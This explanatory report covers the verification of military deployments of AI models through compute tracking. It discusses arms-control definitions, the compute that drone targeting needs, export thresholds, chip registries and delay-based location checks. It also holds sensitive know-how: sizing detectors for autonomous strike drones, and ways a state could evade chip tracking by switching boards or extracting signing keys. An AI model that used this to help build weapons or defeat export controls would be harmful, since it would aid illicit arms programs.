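# Verifying military deployments of AI models through compute tracking

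## What would a count of weapons running one AI model involve?

Compute tracking means following the chips, data centres, rented cloud capacity and trained model files that AI depends on, to learn who can run which AI, and where. Researchers have mostly discussed it as a way to monitor the development of very large AI systems, but it could in principle serve arms control too. Suppose that state B fields attack drones, and state A wants to know how many of them run a particular AI model, M. A may have a treaty with B, or may only want to know what its own forces would face. In either case, someone has to decide what to count before anyone can estimate the number.

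### What goes into the number

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a large set of numbers, called weights, and much less from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a computer works through examples, such as images of vehicles, and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Inference is running the trained model on something new, such as a frame from a drone's camera. Training a large model can occupy a data centre for weeks or months, while a single inference takes very little computing. The weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Fielding another copy of the model therefore requires only a file transfer and a device able to run it, whereas making another warhead requires a factory.

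An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Diplomats in Geneva have spent years negotiating similar wording. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. The definition includes systems whose target parameters an operator set beforehand, and systems that destroy equipment without killing anyone. States still argued over the word "lethal". According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, most wanted to drop it, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it.

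What belongs in the count depends heavily on the word "can" in the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day of the group's September 2026 session that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its primary function or its designers' intended purpose. A drone that a pilot steers on every mission therefore belongs in the count if its software could finish the attack alone. A cannot see that from outside, because two drones from the same production line may differ only in their software. An update could also bring a whole stock of drones under the definition overnight.

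The count also needs a date. It covers only weapons fielded on that date, meaning those that forces have received and can use, so it excludes drones that are on order, half built or already exploded. This distinction hardly matters for warships, but it can matter more than anything else for cheap, single-use attack drones. If B receives 5,000 drones a month and uses up 4,500 (invented figures), a year of production records adds up to 60,000 drones, while the stock has grown by 6,000.

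### Three routes from model to weapon

Even with those points settled, "runs M" can mean several things. Say that B has 10,000 fielded drones.

M may run on board the drone, with its weights stored on a small, low-power computer (an edge module such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin), so that the drone needs no radio link to use them. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, is a weapon of roughly this kind and is already in wide use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as reportedly having AI-based autonomous targeting. Counting these weapons is straightforward in principle, because each drone holds its own copy of M. Perhaps 3,000 of B's 10,000 drones carry one. The physical evidence is the modules, which somebody bought and one of which somebody may recover from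 a wreck with the weights still in its memory. There may be nothing to observe between the factory and the wreck, since the drone doesn't need to contact anyone.

M may instead run in a data centre that sends the drones targets or commands. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' survey of military AI lists command platforms, including the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender, separately from weapons such as the Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter. One installation of M could serve all 10,000 drones, or forty of them this week and none the next. So A has to choose whether to count the drones that could receive M's output, those that did receive it last month, or those that cannot attack without it. A cannot get any of these counts from the number of servers. This arrangement also leaves different traces: purchases of AI accelerators (the high-end chips that data centres use for AI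 work), electricity demand, cloud contracts and network traffic.

This route also makes it less clear what counts as an autonomous weapon. If an officer reviews every target that M proposes and then orders the strike, the drone has not selected the target, so it falls outside the definition. If M's commands go straight to the drone, the Geneva draft's phrase "functionally integrated combination" could plausibly cover the drone and server together. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would put both cases under oversight, because their criteria include AI that only advises on the use of lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it. An analyst using their criteria will therefore report a far larger number than one using the Geneva wording, even with the same evidence.

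In the last case, M only helped to build the drone's software. Engineers can use a model to write guidance code, label training images or generate simulated battles, and the drone then carries none of M's weights. Perhaps 6,000 of B's drones fit that description. Almost all the evidence would lie with the developer, in account records, usage logs and the memories of staff, and a recovered drone might contain no evidence that M was involved. Engineers could also train a small model on M's outputs and install that model on the drone. That drone is not running M in the ordinary sense of the word, but much of its ability came from M, so a treaty would need a rule for this intermediate case.

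So B has 3,000, 10,000 or 6,000 drones that "use" M, depending on what "use" means. Adding the figures would be a mistake, since one drone can be counted in all three. A's question most naturally refers to the 3,000, which is also the figure about which data-centre hardware provides the least information.

### How arms control checks a number

In arms control, verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a state is keeping its obligations. This is essentially the United Nations definition. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) adopts it for AI but warns that computer scientists use the same word for testing whether software behaves as expected.

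The evidence usually starts with a declaration, in which B states what it has and where. A compares the declaration with its own intelligence from satellite images, intercepted communications or trade records, which it can gather without B's permission. Inspectors can then visit a sample of sites. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that was in force from 2011 to 2026, provided for all of this. The parties exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, and could each carry out up to eighteen inspections a year. Under one of the treaty's counting rules, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The rule was a convention that both sides could apply, not an estimate of the true number. A count of drones running M would need similar conventions, for example on whether to count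 a drone with M installed but switched off.

To decide how good the evidence has to be, Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. If the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, Nitze wanted to be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny it the benefit. The standard does not require perfect detection, and Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and resources can find some way to cheat. Mittelsteadt adds that a method that fails Nitze's test can still be worthwhile, because it may discourage cheating if a state cannot be sure of escaping discovery.

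For drones, the standard allows a rough count but requires fast detection. Suppose a treaty allows B 10,000 drones with M on board. If another 500 would not change the course of a battle, A can accept an error of 500, and if it would take another 20,000 to matter, a crude estimate is enough. But while missile silos take months or longer to dig, in view of satellites, B could load M onto 20,000 drones that already carry a suitable computer in about the time it takes to distribute an update. A would have to notice and respond within that time. The treaty could instead limit the drones that are able to run M, whether or not they currently do. A would then check hardware rather than files, but would have to count a great many drones that have never held a copy of M.

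### Why chips became the favoured object

People who work on AI verification favor hardware mainly because everything else is so hard to observe. Mittelsteadt names three obstacles to inspecting the AI in a weapon. An outside observer can't see whether a human or a program controls a given function. Machine learning produces software that even expert engineers struggle to read. And states guard their algorithms closely, so they have little reason to say which systems contain AI, and even less to let inspectors examine them. Many experts had concluded that an inspector would need access to all of a weapon's software, since any unexamined part could hide the program that controls firing. Mittelsteadt considers such access politically unlikely and proposes inspecting only selected parts.

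The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the most capable general-purpose models, gives several reasons why chips look like a much better basis for verification than data or algorithms. These models need computing power, and the amount used to train them has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The hardware sits in large clusters and data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Governments can also withhold chips, which is hardly possible with an algorithm that others have already copied. Inspectors can measure computing capacity in units such as operations per second. Finally, a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

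The board acknowledges several difficulties. Smugglers may divert chips, or someone may tamper with them before they reach a secure site. A developer can avoid checks based on the hardware's location by renting capacity in another country. Checks built into the chips themselves would take years to spread. Expert opinion on making them work between rival states ranges from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

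A further problem is that the board's argument, though a good one about who can train and operate frontier models, does not carry over well to A's question about weapons. Counting chips puts a limit on how much AI B could run but does not show which model the chips are running. Detection is easy when thousands of accelerators are in one building, which is not the case for 3,000 drones in crates. The board's list of things that verification might cover includes the total number of AI chips in use and whether an AI system has served a particular field, such as the military. A could get some way towards verifying the first by tracking hardware alone, but would need to know what the hardware was doing to verify the second.

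### What the law requires

B has no obligation concerning M for A to verify, because no treaty limits how many weapons may run a given model or requires a state to report them. For now, A's number would be an intelligence estimate, and A could not expect a declaration to check it against.

The main forum for changing that is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with 128 states parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a set of possible elements for an instrument, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference considered the matter in November.

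States at the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" rather than open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is openly sympathetic to a treaty, describes the last night. At about two in the morning the draft still included the verb "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028, and Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws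 of war, regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The largest camp wants binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led it at the conference. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in this camp in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though according to Jurist that figure includes states that are merely open to negotiating. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The American position has hardened. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one the next time, arguing that it might lead towards a global governance regime.

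Several other military powers take positions in between. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China supported developing rules within the convention and Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support, but neither called for a treaty. A few days earlier, Türkiye had told the expert group that the group's work should not become a step towards any binding instrument.

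None of the proposals described so far would require a count. The December 2025 draft mentions the quantity of weapons a state holds only once. States that keep autonomous weapons which cannot comply with humanitarian law, for training or for developing countermeasures, may keep only the "minimum quantity necessary" and must destroy them afterwards. Another clause suggests limiting the number of engagements a system may undertake on its own, but this applies to a single operation, not the size of a stock. The draft leaves reviews and investigations to each state. It does not provide for declarations of holdings or inspections, and it does not address which model a weapon runs.

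Later documents also omit limits on the number of weapons. When the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements adopted in September, his list included the definition, humanitarian law, human judgement, risk reduction and accountability, but did not mention stocks or inspections. Even the proposals for a stricter text set no numerical limits. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that the rest may attack only objects that are military by nature. Both rules concern what a weapon may attack, so a state's compliance does not depend on how many weapons it has.

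The November mandate leaves the instrument's content open, so a duty to declare or inspect could still enter the text by 2028. Every participating state would have to consent to it, and Türkiye has already asked the group to record its understanding that nothing in the September report requires a state to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

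## How much computing power does an autonomous weapon need on board?

The computer in an attack drone has to fit inside the airframe, run off the battery and be cheap enough to lose with the aircraft. Designers therefore choose small models, which are enough for most of what current weapons do. The 3,000 drones with M on board could each run it on very little hardware.

### What the on-board computer does

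One job for the onboard computer is navigation. Drones normally find their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. They can instead compare the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia's V2U attack drone probably works this way. In a typical system, the software picks out distinctive features in a frame, such as road junctions, searches the stored pictures for the same arrangement, and works out the drone's position from the match. Motion sensors track the drone's movement between matches, so the software need not do this for every frame.

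The usual tool for target recognition is an object detector, a model that takes in a camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a score for how likely the label is to be right. Most compact detectors are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the image. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to combinations of edges that make up a wheel or a turret. Because the network reuses the same grid at every position, it needs comparatively few weights. To attack a target, separate software has to apply a rule to the detector's output, such as steering towards the highest-scoring truck once its score passes 0.8. The rule may be only a few lines of ordinary code, but adding it can turn a camera drone that labels objects into an autonomous weapon.

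The last job is terminal guidance, steering in the final seconds, when jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link. A tracking program follows the target from frame to frame while the flight controller keeps it in the centre of the picture. The board that runs the tracker could often also run a detector, and that may be enough to include the drone in the count even when a pilot has chosen the target.

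### How large the models are

The memory a model's weights occupy, in bytes, is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights) multiplied by the bits used to store each one and divided by eight. A detector with 25 million parameters at 8 bits each takes 25 megabytes, less than many phone apps. A language model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 3.5 gigabytes.

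Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules have between 4 and 64 gigabytes of memory. The detector would take up well under one percent of the smallest module's memory. The language model would also fit, but it would leave only half a gigabyte for the operating system, the camera images and the model's intermediate results, so an 8-gigabyte module is a more realistic minimum.

Speed matters as well as memory. A detector with about 25 million parameters typically needs about 80 billion arithmetic operations per image, or 2.4 trillion a second at 30 images a second. Programs seldom reach a chip's theoretical peak speed. If this one reaches a quarter of it, the drone needs a chip rated at roughly 10 trillion operations a second. A much smaller detector, with about 3 million parameters and 9 billion operations per image, would need a chip rated at only about 1 trillion. It would miss more targets, particularly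 small or partly hidden ones, but the designer may accept that in a cheap drone.

Some developers are now putting far larger models on board. TechSpot describes a military test in central California in which a system from the startup Scout AI found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. After someone entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and gave tasks to models of around 10 billion parameters running on a ground vehicle and on the drones. The software uses a vision-language-action model. Flaherty's *Swarm control* explains that such a model takes in video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction, and directly outputs commands for the robot.

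At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 5 gigabytes, so an 8-gigabyte Orin could hold it, but it would run slowly. Such a model normally has to read all its weights from memory to produce each token, a fragment of output often shorter than a word. That module reads about 102 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most about twenty tokens a second. This is fast enough to decide which side of a building to approach from, but poorly suited to correcting a dive dozens of times a second. Scout AI's system fits this limit because its 10-billion-parameter models send commands to separate flight-control software.

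The test was a company's demonstration, so it doesn't establish that any army has fielded such drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' survey, which covers public information up to 2024, lists the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT as demonstrated command systems, not as software on board a weapon. It is still safer to assume that weapons already in service use a compact detector.

### How engineers make a model fit

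Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a model's weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Four bits can represent sixteen values, spaced about 0.107 apart across that range, so a weight of 0.40 is rounded to the nearest one, 0.373. Eight bits allow 256 values, so the rounding errors are far smaller. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The model usually loses some accuracy, and engineers test whether the loss matters for the task.

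Distillation produces a different, smaller model. Engineers run a large "teacher" model on many images and train a small "student" model to reproduce its outputs. The teacher might give an image a 70% chance of showing a tank, 25% a truck and 5% a tractor. The student can learn more from these percentages than from the label "tank" alone, because they also show which things look alike. Only the student goes on the drone, so if M is the teacher, its weights never leave the developer's computers.

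Engineers also seldom train a detector from scratch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that many fielded systems rely on models and tools from civilian research. Nvidia offers pretrained object detectors that customers can adapt with their own data. In this process, called fine-tuning, engineers continue training a finished model on new examples, in this case aerial pictures of particular vehicles.

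The figures above also give an estimate of the computing needed to train the 25-million-parameter detector. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as simply processing it, or 240 billion for this model. If engineers train on 20,000 labelled images a hundred times each, the total is 480 quadrillion operations. An H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion a second at 16-bit precision. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would finish in about 80 minutes. Ten attempts with different settings would take less than fourteen GPU-hours (hours of work by one such chip), and collecting and labelling the images would almost certainly cost more.

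Armies have reasons to repeat the exercise often. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the risk that a targeting model trained in forests could misidentify vehicles in a desert. B could prepare a new version for each front by renting no more than one accelerator for a day, which is far too little to stand out in records of data-centre use.

### Drone modules and data-centre chips

Chip makers measure speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Texas Instruments (2023) calculates this figure for one of its vision chips. In each clock cycle, the chip does 1,024 multiplications and adds each result to a running total. By convention, each multiplication and its addition together count as two operations, so at its top speed of a billion cycles per second the chip reaches about 2 TOPS.

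Some advertised speeds assume sparsity, which means that engineers have set many of a model's weights to zero so the chip can skip them. On Nvidia's hardware, this doubles the nominal speed. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that the method tends to reduce accuracy and takes extra effort in training. Qualcomm has an interest in the comparison, since it sells competing chips and usually quotes the lower, "dense" figure, but Nvidia's own documents show the same twofold difference. An early Nvidia data sheet for the Orin NX gives 100 TOPS sparse and 50 dense, and Nvidia's H100 datasheet states that its specifications are half as high without sparsity. The dense figures for the Orin modules below are Nvidia's current specifications divided by two.

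| Hardware | Memory | Advertised TOPS (8-bit, sparse) | Dense TOPS | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano 4GB | 4 GB | 34 | 17 | 25 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 67 | 33.5 | 25 W |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 157 | 78.5 | 40 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 275 | 137.5 | 60 W |
| H100 (SXM version) | 80 GB | 3,958 | 1,979 | 700 W |

One H100 is thus about as fast as 59 of the 8-gigabyte Nano modules, and it draws as much power as 28 of them. The Nano measures about 7 by 4.5 centimetres. Prices differ just as widely. SpecPicks' *NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX 16GB* gives the Orin NX's launch price as $599 and notes that retail prices often differ. H100s have typically sold for tens of thousands of dollars.

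The 8-gigabyte Nano also has about three times the speed that the 25-million-parameter detector requires. Its designers built it for robots that may run several models at once, so a drone carrying a Nano may use only part of its capacity.

### Where the export thresholds fall

American export rules measure chips by "total processing performance", or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction from the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls:

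TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of two matches how the industry counts operations, so in practice one can multiply the dense TOPS on a datasheet by the number of bits. Including the bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

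The controls depend mainly on that score. They cover any chip that scores 4,800 or more. A chip that scores 1,600 or more can also be covered if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, a test that stops sellers from avoiding the limit by using several smaller chips. The controls do not apply to chips that score below 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centres.

An H100 scores 15,832. The 8-gigabyte Orin Nano scores 268 and would have to be eighteen times as fast to reach the main threshold. The largest Orin scores 1,100, so the whole family falls below the entry's lowest figure for processors, even without the exemption for other uses. Ukraine reported a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile in August 2026. In *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, Shilov (2026) pointed out this contrast between controlled accelerators and uncontrolled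 hardware that runs models locally. Sanctions on Russia separately restrict sales by destination, however slow the chip is.

Newer robotics modules come much closer to the threshold. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second for Jetson Thor, at 4 bits and with sparsity. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by the 4-bit length, gives a score of 4,140. A data-centre chip with the same score could need a licence, but a robotics module does not. A successor only 16% faster would reach the threshold. That could eventually matter for drones that run large vision-language models, but not for a drone whose detector runs on a Nano with capacity to spare.

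The US government has meanwhile focused on larger quantities of computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China of certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 case by case, rather than presuming refusal as before. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre providing remote access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule aims to deny those companies enough computing power to train or run advanced models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced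 Semiconductors* (2026). The agency's concerns include advanced conventional weapons, specifically the use of such models to develop them.

### A fleet of 100,000 drones

Suppose B fields 100,000 drones, each with an 8-gigabyte Orin Nano that can perform 33.5 trillion operations a second. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion, so the entire fleet has the computing capacity of roughly 1,700 H100s. At eight H100s to a server, that is about 210 servers.

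There are millions of chips like the H100 worldwide. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites estimated sales of two million for the H200 alone. The H200's processor is about as fast as the H100's. The drone fleet's combined computing power is less than 0.1% of the total for those two million chips.

The fleet's total TPP is 26.8 million, more than twice the November threshold. About 45,000 of the drones would be enough to exceed that threshold. But the rule counts only controlled chips in one data centre or several linked ones, and the fleet's chips are uncontrolled and spread across warehouses and trenches.

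The comparison also shows why a national computing total would be of little use to A. Suppose A knows that B has 100,000 H100s, give or take 1%. That margin of 1,000 H100s is equivalent to about 59,000 drones. The 3,000 drones that carry M, if they use the same module, have the combined capacity of only about 51 H100s, so A couldn't tell from the total whether they exist.

### Could a lower threshold catch them?

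A government could set the limit much lower, and the United States once used a threshold near the right level. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a table by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists an export category with lighter restrictions for chips of 8 TOPS or more. The government has since amended that category. An 8 TOPS threshold would cover every Jetson Orin, but also a great deal of consumer electronics.

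The AI unit in an ordinary laptop processor, AMD's Ryzen AI 7 350, is rated at 50 TOPS, according to *Getting peak TOPS on a Ryzen AI 7 350 NPU*. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* reports a measured speed of about 13.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a phone chip. Both exceed the roughly 10 TOPS that the 25-million-parameter detector needs. Texas Instruments' 2-TOPS vision chip falls below the 2022 line, yet it could run the 3-million-parameter detector at more than 50 images a second, assuming the same one-quarter efficiency. A threshold low enough to include that chip would cover a large share of the world's new phones, laptops and smart cameras.

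B would not need Western chips either. The RK3588, from the Chinese company Rockchip, has an AI unit rated at 6 TOPS and is common on cheap general-purpose boards. At one-quarter efficiency, it could run the larger detector at nearly 19 images a second, which is probably adequate against a slow or stationary vehicle. A Chinese board can still have a Western processor, though. The Chinese firm Leetop built the V2U's computer around Nvidia's Jetson Orin.

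To switch chips, engineers must convert the model for the new chip, check that it still recognises targets and perhaps accept a lower frame rate. Nvidia's ready-made software may be one reason weapon makers go to the trouble of obtaining Jetsons when slower chips would do. But B would have to do this engineering work only once for each design. If B moved from Jetsons to Rockchip boards, its fleet would appear to shrink to an analyst who tracked only Nvidia's modules, even though the number of drones running M stayed the same.

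## Can chips be followed from the factory to their users?

Data-centre accelerators are the easiest AI hardware to track, because a handful of companies make them and a few very large buyers take most of the output. Most tracking tools were designed for them, but even here the tools leave gaps. The small modules inside drones are much harder to track.

### Where inspectors could count output

Making an accelerator begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, lists this monopoly among several bottlenecks in the supply chain. Counting ASML's machines would give an upper limit on the world's output of advanced chips, but that limit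 is far above the number of accelerators because the same machines also print phone processors.

A fabrication plant, nearly always one of TSMC's for advanced chips, then turns the wafers into processors. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI hardware, estimates that the chips shipped in 2025 took 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers. It divided TSMC's revenue from each generation of chips by the price of a wafer, then scaled up to account for TSMC's market share. Only about 12% of that production went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon), so an inspector who counted wafers without knowing which chips were on them would learn very little about AI chips.

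The next two steps are much more informative. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on a shared base. The main packaging process is TSMC's CoWoS, which Koopmanschap and Barten say has no alternative of comparable scale or yield. In 2025 the same four designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging. So nearly everything that leaves a CoWoS line is an AI chip, and it leaves about eight weeks before the finished product ships.

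An inspector would still need access to the factory's records. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch relies on industry estimates, which put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. If each wafer yields 15 accelerators (an invented figure), the high estimate exceeds the low one by 150,000 accelerators a month.

After packaging, many of Nvidia's chips go first to companies that build them into servers, and Nvidia records the sale when it delivers to those companies. The servers then travel to a data centre, where installation can take weeks or months more. Nvidia also holds inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. The numbers of accelerators made, sold and running on any given day are therefore quite different, and anyone counting them has to specify which number they mean.

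### Who owns the accelerators

Epoch has made the most detailed public attempt to trace accelerators to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million accelerators, about 78%, to particular companies. It assigned 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, which include both smaller companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

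Epoch AI based its result for these 15.7 million chips on financial data rather than on tracking individual chips. It divides chip makers' revenue by average prices to estimate the number sold, then splits the total among buyers. For example, financial analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch assumes that Meta bought nothing else, so Meta's share of data-centre sales was about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, a smaller proportion of Meta's published capital spending would have gone to Nvidia during an AI building boom. Epoch thought that unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. It also adds 3–6% to the chip counts of the largest buyers because they pay less per chip.

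The estimates are much tighter when a company publishes details of its equipment. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported 250,000 of them and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch calculated from the growth in both figures during that year that each new chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, used 1,472 watts. For 2025, CoreWeave gave only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts. Epoch allowed for newer chips that draw more than 2,000 watts each and estimated that CoreWeave had installed another 247,000 chips. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

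The table shows Epoch's estimates for Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

| Owner | Main evidence | Estimated holding of Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle | Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates, capital spending | About 60% of the total |
| CoreWeave | Its own reports of chips and power capacity | About 852,000 H100-equivalents |
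| xAI | Capacity of its two large data centres | About 550,000 H100-equivalents |
| Buyers in China, official sales only | Sales of models that Nvidia designed for China, and its reported revenue there | About 400,000 H100-equivalents |
| Everyone else | What remains | Roughly a quarter of the total |

The last row probably consists mostly of "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. There are dozens of them, many outside the United States, and few publish as much as CoreWeave does. The row for China excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch estimates separately and which may well outnumber those sold officially.

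The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch calculates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so a list of owners that was complete in January could miss a large part of the stock by December.

A would have a more basic problem with these figures, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them or where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity from cloud companies and own very few of the chips they use. The developer of M could also rent its chips and so be missing from the data. Locations are harder to establish than owners, and Epoch has identified the building for only about 15% of the 20.2 million accelerators.

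### Registries of individual chips

A registry would replace these estimates with records. It would list each accelerator's serial number, owner and site, and owners would have to report any sale or move. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven included a registry of chip locations.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how chips could be tracked. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, by checking owners' declarations at data centres or by monitoring the factories. They would then make sure the chips stay there, for instance with security cameras. This needs no new technology, but states would have to let inspectors into their data centres. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers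 are learning to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

With a reliable count from the packaging plants, inspectors could also check the registry against production. Suppose the plants report a million finished accelerators in a year and the registry lists 985,000 (invented figures). Someone would have to explain the other 15,000, which may be in transit, in a warehouse, defective or stolen. Without the production count, nobody would know about the gap. Six of the eight proposals include production tracking, but only three include inspections of fabrication plants.

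Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking every new accelerator from factory to data centre, together with controls on transfers and on the factories themselves, would be technically sufficient to keep new accelerators under control. They restrict that judgement to engineering and don't assess commercial or legal obstacles, or how two rival states would check each other's enforcement, which is A's main problem with B. If B makes its own accelerators, as China does through Huawei, A would need B's consent to count them at the factory. The millions of accelerators already sold would enter the registry only through declarations, so B could leave some out.

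### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification checks a registry entry without sending anyone to the site. A trusted server sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, and returns the result. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

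maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip it can cover 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit is safer, because a cheat might use a faster radio link for part of the route. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables bend and the network equipment and signing add delay.

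A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply would prove much less, because the chip might be in China or near the server on a congested network. Someone could also delay replies to make a chip seem farther away. Relaying messages through another location could not make it seem closer, because the relay adds delay.

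Precision depends on having servers near the chip. A server can show that a chip is within 150 kilometres of it only if the whole exchange takes no more than one millisecond. If B is a large country and all of A's servers are outside it, A could set only very loose limits on the location of chips deep inside B. Servers inside B would give tighter limits, but A would have to be sure that B had not moved them or tampered with them.

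Scher and Thiergart regard the private key as the main weakness. If B extracts the key from a chip, it can install the key in an ordinary computer close to the server and move the chip anywhere. The computer's replies would be fast and correctly signed. The method also requires the chip to be on and connected to a network, which is normal for an accelerator in a commercial data centre.

Alphabet may already use something similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. Its task is easier than A's because it owns the chips, the buildings and the network.

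### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that customers install to follow the performance of their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 the company made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to estimate whether chips are at an authorised site. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), about half a percent of Epoch's 20.2 million.

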